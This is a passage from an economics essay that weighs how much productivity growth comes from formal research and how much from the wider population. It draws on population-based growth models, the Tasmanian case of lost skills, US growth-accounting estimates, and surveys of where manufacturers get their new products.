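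The model also predicts the order of the regions better than their population densities. When Kremer set g to match the Old World's density in 1500, the model predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. That value of g was about six times what the world population data imply. He suggests several possible reasons, such as too low an estimate of the population in 10,000 BC. The regional test is decent evidence that large populations progress faster, but it is much too rough to measure how much faster.

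### Counting people or counting researchers

Even if Kremer is entirely right about population, his results barely bear on whether professional researchers or everybody else produced the inventions. In its general form, his equation is:

growth of technology = constant × (population)^λ × (technology)^(−β)

This is Jones's idea production function with population in place of researchers. Suppose that inventors are always a fraction f of the population. The number of inventors is then f × population, and:

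(f × population)^λ = f^λ × population^λ

Since f never changes, f^λ is also a constant, and the two equations make identical predictions. If everybody in a society of a million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of inventing something each year, the society produces about 100 inventions a year. So does a society of a million in which 1,000 specialists each have a 1 in 10 chance and the other 999,000 people invent nothing. If both populations double and the share of specialists stays the same, both societies produce about 200. Kremer states explicitly that population speeds up technology if the share of resources that goes to research stays constant.

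That share did change in the twentieth century, when research grew much faster than population. But by then population was no longer a good proxy for technology, so we have to use TFP instead, and recent TFP growth has been too steady to distinguish the two views. To fit Jones's data for 1950 to 1993, λ/β must be 0.30 if only researchers count, and about 1.2 if all workers count equally, because the workforce grew much more slowly than research did. With these values, both versions reproduce the growth of those years exactly.

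Jones's long-run growth rate of 0.36% a year, for a world in which research stops taking a larger share of the workforce, applies only if researchers alone drive progress. If everybody contributes, technology keeps growing at its 1950–1993 rate of 1.46% a year for as long as the workforce grows as it did then, because the share of workers in research doesn't matter. To choose between these views, a forecaster needs evidence from places or periods in which the number of researchers changed independently of the number of people.

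Kremer also roughly estimated the exponents by combining the historical pattern with modern growth of 2% a year in technology and 1% in population. He got a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. That λ is above Jones's maximum of 1, and would mean that doubling the population produces about 2.3 times as many new ideas. The inputs are too crude for the exact number to be reliable, but λ could exceed 1 if, as the economist Simon Kuznets thought, people in larger populations are more inventive because they can specialise and have more contact with one another.

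### Learning from one another

Contact also helps a society keep the skills it has. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) argue in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* that a small isolated society has few inventors and is more likely to lose a complicated technology, through bad luck or because people learn it incompletely. On this view, people who never invent anything can still be essential to progress, because they preserve inventions and pass them on.

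Tasmania is the best-known case. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, after some 10,000 years of isolation. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, puts their toolkit at about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these plus hundreds of others, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had once made bone tools too, but they stopped. At one site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 7,000 years ago to 15 to 1 4,000 years ago, and the bone tools later disappeared, although stone tools improved somewhat over the same period.

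To explain how a society could lose some skills while improving others, Henrich built a model of copying. Everybody in a new generation tries to imitate the most skilled person in the previous one. Most do worse than their model, but people make different mistakes and try different things, so a lucky few do better. Whether average skill rises or falls depends on how much the typical learner loses, how much the results vary, and how many learners there are (N):

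change in average skill = −(typical loss) + (spread of results) × (0.577 + ln N)

The natural logarithm, ln N, rises by about 0.69 whenever N doubles. It appears because the best of many attempts tends to be better than the best of a few.

Suppose a difficult skill, such as making a fishing net, has a typical loss of 8 units and a spread of 1 (these values are invented). With 4,000 learners, ln N is about 8.3, and average skill rises by about 0.9 in each generation. With 1,000 learners, ln N is about 6.9, and average skill falls by about 0.5. The break-even point is about 1,700 learners. For an easier skill, with a typical loss of 5, average skill rises with either number of learners, and the break-even point is only about 80. If the rising sea reduced the number of people Tasmanians could learn from, they could have lost their difficult skills while still improving the easy ones.

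Henrich compares the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar or harsher climate but were at least twice as numerous. The Fuegians made arrows in a 14-step process with seven different tools, and had nets, harpoons and sewn clothing. This makes it hard to argue that cold-climate hunters had no use for such things.

Henrich's model gives population size a much smaller role than Kremer's does. In Kremer's simple model, doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology. In Henrich's, doubling adds the same amount whether a society goes from 1,000 learners to 2,000 or from a million to two million. All improvement in Henrich's model starts with whoever happens to do best, and the rest of the population matters because it makes a lucky result more likely and then copies it.

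### The dispute over Tasmania

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the account of Tasmania. They mainly object to the assumption that learners copy the most skilled person. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations where people copy only their parents, or copy what most people do, larger populations are no more skilled. They add that people who fall behind can practise more, which the model leaves out.

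They also dispute that Tasmanians lost their most difficult skills. In their view, bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after giving them up, Tasmanians were still weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which is harder. If this is right, a theory that predicts the loss of the most difficult skills would be wrong about which skill Tasmanians lost.

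Their broadest evidence comes from studies that compare the tools of many societies. They found eight that tested population size against at least one other explanation, such as the risk of running out of food. Two of these, one of 10 groups in Oceania and one of 45 small farming and herding societies, found that larger populations had more complex tools. The other six found no effect of population once they allowed for the alternatives. *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) extends the challenge to population-based explanations of the Stone Age record more generally.

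Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They point out that the original model had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the best person only 10% of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes at a tenth of the speed, but the break-even number of learners stays the same. The effect of population disappears only if nobody ever copies anyone more successful. That would be odd, and there is evidence against it. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn first from their parents and then from great hunters.

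Laboratory experiments support the mechanism too. In an experiment by Maxime Derex and others (2013), which Henrich and colleagues cite, groups of 2 to 16 people made virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. The larger groups were better at retaining the knowledge needed for the harder task. An hour in a laboratory is very different from 10,000 years on an island, but the experiment does show that the effect can occur.

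They answer the comparisons between societies by arguing that the theory concerns the number of people who share information, which a census does not measure. A tribe of 500 that trades with its neighbours may learn from thousands. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, and the same objection would apply to any supportive study that relied on a census. They leave Tasmania for a separate paper and argue that one case matters little. The reply is convincing about how people learn but much less convincing about whether population explains the actual record.

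Vaesen and colleagues also point out that larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time boat-builder gets better at building boats even if fewer people know how to build them. Neither of the two supportive studies controlled for specialisation. If specialisation is what makes larger societies better at technology, their success is partly evidence that professional researchers drive progress, since researchers are specialists in finding things out.

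### The collective brain

Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich apply the theory to modern societies in "Innovation in the collective brain" (2016). They argue that new ideas mostly come from luck, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas, and that a society's social networks work like a brain made up of many people. Innovation speeds up when more people are in contact, when they learn from each other more accurately, and when they vary more in what they know and try. On this account, famous inventors were often people who happened to come across several ideas that could be combined, which would explain why two or three people often arrive at the same invention at about the same time.

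The theory gives a reason to expect that faster research would not speed up technological progress in proportion. Even if laboratories made ten times as many discoveries, factories and users would still have to hear about them, understand them and adapt them. But written instructions, standard parts and video have made copying far more reliable than it was for a Tasmanian toolmaker, so this step may now limit progress less. Professional researchers are also unusually well connected, because they read each other's papers, go to conferences and change employers. If progress comes from exchange, a large part of it could therefore still come from them.

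It is hard to tell from city data whether the wider population or professional researchers drive innovation. Henrich and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Luís Bettencourt and others as evidence that larger populations innovate faster. The study found that larger American cities produce more patents per person, as one would expect if people become more inventive when they have more people to learn from. But it also found that employment in private R&D rises even faster with city size than patents do, so the extra patents may come from the extra researchers.

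## How much productivity growth comes from formal research

Productivity statistics offer a more direct test than ancient populations or city patents. Economists can estimate how much research added to a country's growth in recent decades and compare that with the total. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett did this for the United States in the Epoch AI essay that objected to crediting research with all TFP growth. Their calculation uses four figures, all in percentage points a year:

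- Privately financed R&D added about 0.2 to TFP growth between 1988 and 2022, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).
- Publicly financed R&D added about another 0.2. It is only about a quarter of all R&D spending, but Erdil and Barnett relied on an estimate that it produces a quarter of TFP growth.
- TFP grew by 0.8.
- Labour productivity grew by 1.9.

Formal research therefore produced half of TFP growth (0.4 of 0.8 points) and about a fifth of labour productivity growth (0.4 of 1.9 points). Erdil and Barnett emphasise the smaller share. They attribute about half of labour productivity growth to capital deepening, and much of the rest to better management and the other non-research causes their essay lists, though they don't measure any of these.

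The half is closer to the research share, s, because labour productivity also grows through extra machines and longer schooling.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) has newer figures for American private business outside farming:

| Points per year | 1987–2024 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| From more capital per hour | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
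| (of which R&D capital) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| From a more skilled and experienced workforce | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TFP growth | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| (of which private R&D) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Erdil and Barnett copied the private research figure correctly, but private research appears twice in the table, once under capital and once under TFP, and they counted it only once. The small differences in the totals presumably come from revisions and the extra years.

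### How the BLS estimates the contribution of private research

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) explains why there are two entries. A drug company that develops a new treatment earns a direct return by selling it, and competitors who learn from the treatment receive a spillover. The official accounts treat the company's research as an investment, like a new building, so the direct return appears under capital and only the spillover raises TFP.

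The 0.2 is therefore the right figure to compare with TFP growth, but it is too low to compare with labour productivity growth, which includes both effects. The table rounds the direct effect to 0.1. A more precise index of this effect, in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, rose from 96.8 in 1987 to 101.5 in 2024, or about 0.13% a year. Including it raises research's contribution to 0.53 points, and its share of labour productivity growth from 21% to 28%.

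This also weakens a check that Erdil and Barnett made on their result. They noted that capital deepening accounts for about 50% of labour productivity growth and private R&D for about 10%, which is similar to the ratio of American investment in capital ($5 trillion a year) to private spending on R&D ($1 trillion). But the 10% consists of spillovers, which go to other firms, so it shouldn't influence how much a firm chooses to spend. The firm cares about the direct return, so the similar ratios are partly a coincidence.

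To estimate the spillover, the BLS first adds up past research spending, adjusts it for inflation, and subtracts an allowance for research that has gone out of date. This gives a stock of research. It then calculates:

contribution to growth = return × increase in the stock / previous year's output

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that private research returns 30% a year. According to its *Contribution (1987-2019) and Stocks (1963-2019) of Research and Development (R&D)*, the research stock rose from $1,591.6 billion to $1,701.1 billion in 2002, measured in 2012 dollars. At a 30% return, the extra $109.5 billion produces about $33 billion of output a year, which was 0.34% of the sector's total output. By 2012 the stock was growing much more slowly, and the contribution had fallen to 0.07 percentage points.

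The 30% return is an assumption, which the BLS chose after reviewing many studies of firms and industries and some calculations of what individual corporate projects had earned. The BLS uses the same return every year, so its estimate changes only when research spending changes relative to output. If research became less productive, as Bloom and colleagues found, the estimate would not reflect the decline. The BLS considered a formula in which the return falls as the stock grows faster than output, but rejected it because the implied fall was artificially sharp.

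The estimated contribution of research to productivity growth depends heavily on the assumed return to R&D. Comin (2004), in *R&D: A Small Contribution to Productivity Growth*, argues that research matters much less than most economists think, but first presents the evidence for a large contribution. Typical studies find that a firm's own research returns 20% to 50% a year and that research by other firms returns 40% to 80%, for a total of about 70% to 100%. American spending on non-defence R&D averaged 1.6% of national income after the Second World War. Multiplying that share by the total return gives 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points of growth a year, enough to explain all TFP growth.

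Comin distrusts those studies because well-run firms probably do more research and also become more productive for other reasons. Some of the benefits of good management would then look like benefits of research when economists compare firms with each other. He points out that the effect of research almost disappears when they compare each firm or industry only with itself over time. This worry is reasonable, and it also applies to many of the studies behind the BLS's 30%. But research budgets change slowly, so comparing a firm only with itself discards most of the useful variation, and a weak result doesn't show that the true effect is small.

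### What government research adds

Erdil and Barnett's other 0.2 points come from an early version of a study by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens. The effect of government research is hard to measure mainly because politicians may spend more on it when the economy is doing well, or cut it during a crisis that also hurts productivity. To deal with this, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five federal agencies: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation. They used this history and statistical controls to isolate changes that were largely unexpected and probably not caused by other influences on productivity.

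They then followed the economy for 15 years after each change, using quarterly data from 1948 to 2021. Extra money for non-defence research slowly raised business TFP, and the effect became statistically clear after 8 to 15 years. Patents, science doctorates and the number of researchers also rose. A budget increase that made the stock of government research 1% larger eventually raised TFP by about 0.2%.

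Some of that 0.2% came from public construction. State and local governments also built more schools, universities, roads and water systems in the years after a budget increase, and these make businesses more productive. After removing this effect, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that a 1% larger stock of government research raises TFP by about 0.11%. Non-defence research makes up about half of the stock, so a 1% increase in non-defence research alone raises TFP by about 0.06%.

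The stock of non-defence research averaged 3.9% of national income, so making it 1% larger costs about 0.039% of national income. If that increase adds 0.06% to output every year, the return is roughly 150% a year. *The Returns to Government R&D* estimates a return of 140% to 210%, compared with 150% to 300% in an earlier version.

The December 2025 version also lowers government research's share of postwar business TFP growth, from about a quarter in the version that Erdil and Barnett used to about a fifth. This barely changes their total. A fifth of 0.8 is 0.16, so all formal research would contribute 0.36 points, or 45% of TFP growth.

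A bigger problem is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) itself estimates that government research added an average of only 0.05 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 1987 to 2016, compared with 0.14 for private research (*Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy*, 2018). Both figures are for the whole economy, which makes them somewhat smaller than figures for business alone. The stock of public research was larger than the private stock throughout, but the BLS assumed that public research returns only 10% a year.

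The BLS had little evidence for the 10%. It relied mainly on one study, by Dominique Guellec and Bruno van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, of 16 rich countries between 1980 and 1998, in which public research raised productivity at least as much as private research did. The BLS was reluctant to accept this on the basis of one study, because much public research has no commercial purpose and large parts of it had probably returned almost nothing. It judged a return of 10% to 15% likely and used 10%. If public research instead returned 30%, the rate the BLS assumes for private research, it would contribute about 0.15 points.

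Fieldhouse and Mertens' estimate is better evidence than a cautious guess, but it may still be too high for this purpose. It is an average for the whole period since the war, and government research has grown much more slowly since the 1960s, so a calculation for 1988 to 2022 should probably use a smaller contribution. They calculate that slower growth of all public capital, including research and infrastructure, explains 0.36 to 0.43 points of the roughly one-point fall in American TFP growth. On the other hand, the one-fifth leaves out defence research. They found no clear effect of defence research within 15 years, but allow that its benefits may take longer to arrive.

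The BLS note gives examples of how large the occasional success can be. Military agencies supported early computers and the network that became the internet. Specialists generally considered government energy research in the 1970s ineffective, yet the Department of Energy had supported research at Mitchell Energy that later made it possible to extract gas by fracking. If a few projects produce most of the return, the average return over a few decades depends heavily on whether one of them succeeded in that period.

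A newer study of patents by Paolo Surico and others, described in London Business School's *Who really drives innovation*, found that 2% of American patents account for about 20% of productivity growth, and that these patents come disproportionately from government-funded research. It also found that productivity tends to surge several years after periods with unusually many government-backed patents. The 20% mostly covers the same research that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied, so it supports their estimate but shouldn't be added to it.

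Adding the gains from public and private research together may also count some of them twice. When a company turns a university discovery into a product, the university and the company can both seem responsible for the same gain. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that government research leads firms to do somewhat more research of their own, so their estimate may include a little of what the BLS credits to firms.

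### Comin's upper bound

Comin instead asked how valuable new technology could be, given how little firms spend on developing it. This approach doesn't require an estimate of the return to research.

He began with free entry, the assumption that anybody who expects to profit from research can start doing it. If new inventions were worth much more than they cost to develop, more firms would do research until the extra profit was gone. If they were worth less, firms would cut back. In the long run, the value of a year's inventions should therefore equal that year's spending on research.

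Comin's 2003 draft works through an example with rough numbers. Inventors sell products that contain their technology for 20% more than they cost to make, so a sixth of the price is profit. These products are capital goods, which receive about a third of national income, so the owners of all existing technology earn a sixth of a third, or 5.6% of national income. To find the growth rate of technology at which research breaks even, he used this equation:

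growth of technology = (discount rate − growth of output) / (profits / research spending − 1)

The discount rate is how much less investors value money for each year they have to wait for it. With a discount rate of 7%, output growth of 3.4% and research spending of 2% of national income, this gives:

growth of technology = (7% − 3.4%) / (5.6% / 2% − 1) = 2%

Put more simply, on these numbers all existing technology is worth about one year's national income. Firms spend 2% of national income on research each year, so if they break even, each year's new technology is worth about 2% of the existing stock. Comin assumed that a 1% increase in technology raises productivity by about 0.1%, so research adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

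Using his full model, he concluded that the contribution must be less than 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of the 2.2% annual growth in American labour productivity. That is at most 14% to 23% of growth, close to Erdil and Barnett's figure of a fifth, although his bound already includes at least some of the investment in new capital goods that results from research.

One objection is that inventions benefit many people besides the inventor, so what an inventor expects to earn may be a poor guide to their total value. Comin replied that companies can benefit from most R&D only by buying the product that contains it. A chip maker, for example, has to buy a new etching machine to benefit from it. If such machines make their users far more productive, users will want more of them, and the inventor's profits will rise. Each invention is then worth more, but the same research spending must have paid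 for fewer of them.

He also considered spillovers from one research project to the next. If today's research made tomorrow's much cheaper, firms would keep increasing the share of their resources they devote to research. In a steadily growing economy that share is constant, so he concluded that these spillovers can't be very large.

Comin's argument depends on inventors capturing a predictable part of the value they create. If competition cuts the mark-up from 20% to 10% and nothing else in his rough example changes, the estimated growth of technology rises from 2% to 7% a year, and its contribution to productivity growth rises from 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. The estimates rise because each invention earns less, so the same spending must have produced more inventions. In his full model, the mark-up also limits how much technology can raise productivity, so the true effect would be smaller,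 but the rough example shows how sensitive the result could be to the mark-up.

Some knowledge also spreads without a sale, as when a factory manager reads about a chemical process or hires somebody who knows it. Comin explicitly excluded this possibility for firms that make final products. Free entry also describes government research poorly, because the NIH doesn't fund cancer studies to break even. Comin's bound is most persuasive for private research on equipment and components, and much less so for formal research as a whole.

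### High returns from a small budget

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones of the idea production function) and the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers reached a much more favourable conclusion about research. They compared total spending on innovation with the total growth that results, so they did not have to measure each spillover separately. Gains that one company makes at another's expense cancel out in the total, and the benefits a discovery brings to other firms are included.

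In its simplest form, the calculation is:

benefit per dollar = (growth from research / discount rate) / research spending as a share of output

Suppose an economy spends 2.5% of its output on research, and a year's research permanently raises output by 1% (these numbers are only for illustration). With a discount rate of 5%, a permanent 1% gain is worth 20% of one year's output, or $8 for every dollar spent on research. If the gain takes ten years to arrive, its present value falls to about $5 per dollar spent.

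Jones and Summers adjusted their estimates for such delays, the cost of the new capital that innovations require, and learning by doing, all of which reduce the return. They also considered benefits to health and to other countries, which raise it. They concluded that even under conservative assumptions the benefits are "many multiples" of the cost. *Each Dollar of R&D Investment in the United States Returns $5* (2021), a summary by the Washington think tank ITIF, puts the return at about $5 per dollar.

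Research can have a high return without producing most growth. If we replace the 1% in the example with Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 percentage points, each dollar spent on research still returns $3.20, before accounting for any delay. The return is high because research spending is a small share of the economy. Someone can therefore believe both that governments should spend far more on research and that most productivity growth comes from other sources.

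The calculation also requires an estimate of how much growth innovation spending causes, so it can't be used to produce that estimate. If factory workers produced half of the growth without this spending, the return on research would be half as high. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the calculation can't separate public from private research either.

Comin does disagree with Jones and Summers about policy. He thought that American spending on research might already be about right, whereas their estimate of several dollars returned per dollar spent implies that it is far too low. Comin inferred the value of research from what firms are willing to pay for it, while Jones and Summers inferred it from the growth that followed. His method underestimates the value if inventors capture only a small part of the benefits, and theirs overestimates it if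 much of the growth would have happened without the spending. Both conditions probably hold to some extent, so research likely contributes more than Comin's bound but less than all TFP growth.

### Investment that follows from new technology

A more basic problem with Erdil and Barnett's figure of one-fifth is that they treat capital deepening as a separate source of growth, although new technology prompts some of it, as the BLS acknowledges in its 2012 note.

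Suppose a discovery raises TFP by 1%, so the economy produces 1% more from the same labour and capital. If people continue to invest the same share of their income, investment also rises by 1%, and eventually so does the capital stock. Labour receives about 0.6 of national income and capital 0.4, so 1% more capital raises output by another 0.4%. That leads to further investment, which adds 0.16%, and so on:

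1% + 0.4% + 0.16% + … = 1% / 0.6 = 1.67%

The series ends when capital has grown as much as output. The standard growth model in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Can China Catch Up with Greece* (2023) has a constant ratio of capital to output in the long run. Charles Jones used the same reasoning when he counted capital's contribution to growth only to the extent that capital grew faster than output.

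If capital responds fully, Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 points of TFP growth become 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67 points of labour productivity growth. That is 35% of the total. Adding the direct return to private research raises it further:

| Estimate of research's contribution | Points per year | Share of labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| With the BLS's low figure for government research | 0.25 | 13% |
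| Erdil and Barnett | 0.40 | 21% |
| Plus the direct return to private research | 0.53 | 28% |
| Erdil and Barnett, plus investment that follows | 0.67 | 35% |
| Plus both | 0.84 | 44% |

(The last row divides by 0.63 instead of 0.6, because R&D capital receives about 0.03 of national income and its contribution is already in the 0.53.)

The higher figures assume that capital has had time to adjust, which can take decades. If research suddenly sped up, labour productivity would respond less at first than these rows suggest. Some investment also has causes other than the growth of technology. In the BLS figures, American capital grew about 0.4 percentage points a year faster than output between 1987 and 2025, which technology growth does not explain on this simple model.

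None of this changes research's share of TFP growth. A better way of organising a warehouse leads to investment just as a laboratory discovery does, so the correction multiplies both contributions by the same amount. If research produced all 0.8 points of TFP growth, its share of labour productivity growth would be about 70%, and if it produced half, 35%. Counting the direct return to private research adds 0.13 points both to research's contribution and to total technological progress. If research produced half of TFP growth, this would raise its share of technological progress from 50% to 57% (0.53 out of 0.93 points).

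Some of the money also pays for laboratories and equipment, as Erdil and Barnett mention. Formal research therefore contributes more than professional researchers would if their numbers grew but their equipment didn't.

### The other half of TFP growth

The other half of TFP growth is what remains after subtracting two uncertain estimates from a third, so it is not a direct measure of the wider population's contribution. Some of it probably came from research.

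The estimates cover only research that American firms and governments paid for, but American companies also use discoveries from Germany, Japan and elsewhere. If foreign research added a hypothetical 0.2 points a year, the research share would rise from 50% to 75%. The estimates may also miss research that takes decades to raise productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens could follow each budget change for only 15 years, and some growth in the 1990s probably came from military and space research of the 1950s and 1960s.

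Much of the remaining growth may not come from invention. The BLS describes TFP as the combined result of technological change, greater efficiency, returns to scale, the movement of resources between uses, and other factors. A shop that adopts a rival's twenty-year-old stock system, for example, raises TFP without inventing anything. *Productivity slowdown* (Boppart and Li, 2021) relates TFP growth to differences between firms' mark-ups as well as to innovation. If some firms charge far more above cost than others, customers buy too little from them and the economy produces less than it could with the same technology.

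The remainder also includes measurement errors. If statisticians fail to notice that a new product is better than the one it replaced, they treat some of its higher price as inflation and underestimate growth. The progress they miss could have come from a laboratory or from a user's workshop.

Some of these influences can be negative, so the remainder isn't even an upper limit on what the wider population contributes. Suppose production workers, managers and users added 0.7 points to annual TFP growth, while a shift of resources to less productive firms subtracted 0.3 points. The remainder would be 0.4. It would also be 0.4 if the wider population added only 0.1 points and better use of existing resources added 0.3.

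Other improvements by the wider population are not counted in TFP. The BLS counts software as capital. Between 1987 and 2024, non-R&D intellectual property, which is mostly software, added about 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, slightly more than R&D capital did. A programmer who writes a scheduling system for a hospital may be doing routine work by the OECD's tests, even if the system lets the same nurses treat more patients. The accounts would record her work as investment, and any new idea in it would appear as more capital per hour worked.

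## Where firms and households get new products and methods

Growth accounting leaves about half of American TFP growth unexplained, and it can't show whether customers, machine operators or foreign laboratories produced that half. In surveys, economists ask a firm, an inventor or a member of the public who came up with a particular new product. The answers are good evidence about where ideas originate but weaker evidence about growth, because a simple count gives a new drug and a new kind of folder the same weight.

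### New products in American manufacturing

Arora, Cohen and Walsh (2014), in *The Acquisition and Commercialization of Invention in American Manufacturing*, surveyed more than 6,000 companies by telephone to find out where manufacturers get their new products. Among manufacturers with at least ten employees, 42% had launched a new or significantly improved product between 2007 and 2009. For 16% of manufacturers, the most important of these products was new to the whole industry. Examples from the survey include phase-change memory chips and a drug to prevent bone decay, but also antioxidant chocolates and a hanging folder with a tab that slides easily.

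Only about 30% of the companies responded, but official surveys found similar rates of innovation, with 17% of manufacturers in Britain and 22% in Germany launching something new to their market.

The interviewers then asked the innovating firms whether anyone outside the firm had originated their most important new product, by creating the overall design, developing the prototype or conceiving the technology. Forty-nine percent said yes. About a third of those firms named more than one source, so the sources in the table add up to more than 49%.

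| Outside source of the most important new product | Share of innovating manufacturers |
|---|---|
| Any outside source | 49% |
| Customer | 27% |
| Supplier | 14% |
| Another firm in the same industry | 8% |
| Consultant, commercial laboratory or engineering contractor | 8% |
| Independent inventor | 7% |
| University or government laboratory | 5% |

The 49% includes sources that employ professional researchers, such as universities, government laboratories and many contractors, so it does not measure the wider population's share. A supplier may also have done the work in its own R&D department, as when a chemical company develops a new coating for a car maker.

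The same is true of many customers, because a manufacturer's customers are often other companies. In industries that mainly supply other businesses, 30% of innovating firms named a customer as a source, compared with 18% in industries that make final goods. The interviewers did not ask whether the person at the customer's company who had the idea worked in research. Independent inventors are the only group in the table that clearly belongs to the wider population.

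Researchers didn't produce all of the other 51% either. Arora and colleagues cite a separate analysis of the same survey, which found that R&D produced 89% of the innovations that came from inside the firm. The innovating firms' own R&D therefore produced about 45% of all the products (89% of 51%), and their other employees produced about 6%.

The wider population's share could then be anywhere from 6%, if researchers originated every outside invention, to 55%, if they originated none. Both extremes are implausible. Suppose researchers originated half of the inventions from customers, suppliers and other firms, and all of those from universities and contractors. If credit is divided among the sources when a firm has several, the wider population's share is a little under 30%. The half is a guess, and the survey doesn't rule out a third or two thirds.

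Many of these inventions also had more than one contributor. Of the firms that explained how they had acquired an outside invention, 61% had worked on it with the source, through a joint venture or cooperative R&D. Another 37% had used a licence, a service contract or the purchase of another company, though some of those had cooperated as well. A firm would have reported an outside source even if its own engineers had spent a year developing an invention that began with a customer's complaint and a rough prototype.

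### Innovation without a research department

Almost all the manufacturers that launched something new to their industry (94%) did some R&D, but 45% of firms whose product was new only to themselves reported none. Huang, Arundel and Hollanders (2010), in *How firms innovate*, similarly found that almost half of the innovative firms in an official survey of 15 European countries from around 2000 did no R&D of their own.

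Much of the European figure reflects the spread of existing technology, so it is weaker evidence for the wider population than it seems. In these surveys, a firm can count as innovative for adopting a machine that its competitors already use. Huang and colleagues found that firms tended to innovate without R&D if they had weak in-house capabilities and got their information from suppliers and competitors. Firms that developed new products or applied for patents were more likely to do research. A furniture maker with no researchers may become much more productive by buying its first computer-controlled saw, but the company that designed the saw probably employed several.

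Surveys of inventors avoid this problem by starting from inventions that a patent office has accepted as new. Walsh and Nagaoka (2009), in *Who Invents?*, surveyed the inventors of 1,919 American and 3,658 Japanese patents. They chose "triadic" patents, where the owner had obtained a patent in the United States and also applied in Japan and Europe, an expense few owners take on for a trivial invention.

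In this sample, 64% of the American inventors and 70% of the Japanese worked in stand-alone R&D units. Only 8.5% of the Americans and 5% of the Japanese worked in manufacturing units, and some of those may have been research staff the firm had placed there. Most of the others worked in R&D units attached to another department, or in departments such as software. Among the American inventors, 94% had a degree and 46% had a doctorate.

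Professional researchers therefore produced at least two thirds of these valuable patents. But patents are a biased sample of inventions. In the manufacturing survey, firms patented 65% of the innovations that came from universities, contractors and independent inventors, but only 29% of those that came from customers. A machinist's better way of holding a part in place may be impossible to patent or easier to keep secret. Triadic patents probably overrepresent large companies too, and Walsh and Nagaoka found that inventors from outside R&D were more common in small ones.

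In *Inventing while you work*, Lee and Walsh (2016) propose a reason that the balance differs between kinds of technology. People in every part of a firm learn things from their ordinary work that can lead to inventions. How well this works compared with R&D depends on the generality of the knowledge involved (how easily people can transfer it between settings) and its visibility (how clearly people can see the results of what they do).

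A machinist who slows down a drill sees at once that fewer parts crack, so she can learn a great deal in a week of normal production. A worker who packs tablets can't learn on the job whether they prevent heart attacks, because the results appear years later in patients, and only a trial with thousands of them can separate the tablets' effect from chance. One would therefore expect the wider population to contribute more to improving drilling methods than to developing drugs.

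The manufacturing survey shows a similar contrast in the role of customers, who were a source for 49% of innovating semiconductor firms but only 9% of innovating drug companies. The drug figure is based on just 30 firms. A company that buys chips can measure exactly how they fall short. A single research share for the whole economy therefore averages over industries that may differ enormously.

### Counting inventions and weighing them

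Customers are the largest outside source of inventions by number, but not by sales. Arora and colleagues asked each firm what share of its 2009 sales came from its most important innovation. They compared customers as sources with "technology specialists", their term for universities, contractors and independent inventors.

Customers supplied 59% of the innovations that came from either customers or specialists, but specialists supplied 71% of those that brought in more than half of a firm's sales. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for the firm's size, age and industry and for whether it did R&D. With those controls, inventions from customers accounted for a share of sales about 16% smaller than inventions from inside the firm did, while inventions from specialists accounted for a share about 43% larger. Firms with specialists' inventions were also more likely to buy new equipment,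 hire people with different skills and gain market share.

Arora and colleagues argue that firms use so many of their customers' inventions, even if these are worth less, because they cost less. A customer usually wants the manufacturer to make the product and may give the idea away. A specialist gains only from the price it can charge, and the manufacturer has to find the specialist and negotiate a contract.

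This difference in cost could raise the average value of specialists' inventions even if specialists are no better at inventing, because a firm that has to pay a lot for an invention will accept only promising ones. But a high price can't add strong inventions to the specialists' record, and specialists supplied two and a half times as many of the top sellers as customers did.

Sales are a poor measure of some benefits, however. Suppose an aircraft maker shows its supplier how to make a bolt that takes half as long to fit. The supplier may sell few extra bolts, while the aircraft maker saves thousands of hours of labour. In the survey, the customer's invention would appear to have little value. Arora and colleagues mention an earlier study of scientific instruments, which found that users' innovations had less commercial value than manufacturers', though the users' innovations may have had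 greater scientific value.

The specialists include independent inventors as well as universities and contractors, so weighting by value doesn't simply move credit from the wider population to researchers. The team also ran its comparisons with these three groups separated, and in most of them it could not show that independent inventors' products were worth less than those from universities or contractors.

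The survey's interviewers also asked firms that had used an outside invention whether they could have got it elsewhere, and only a third said they could. If the other two thirds would have launched nothing new without their original source, the share of manufacturers that innovate would have been about 11% without those sources, instead of 16%.

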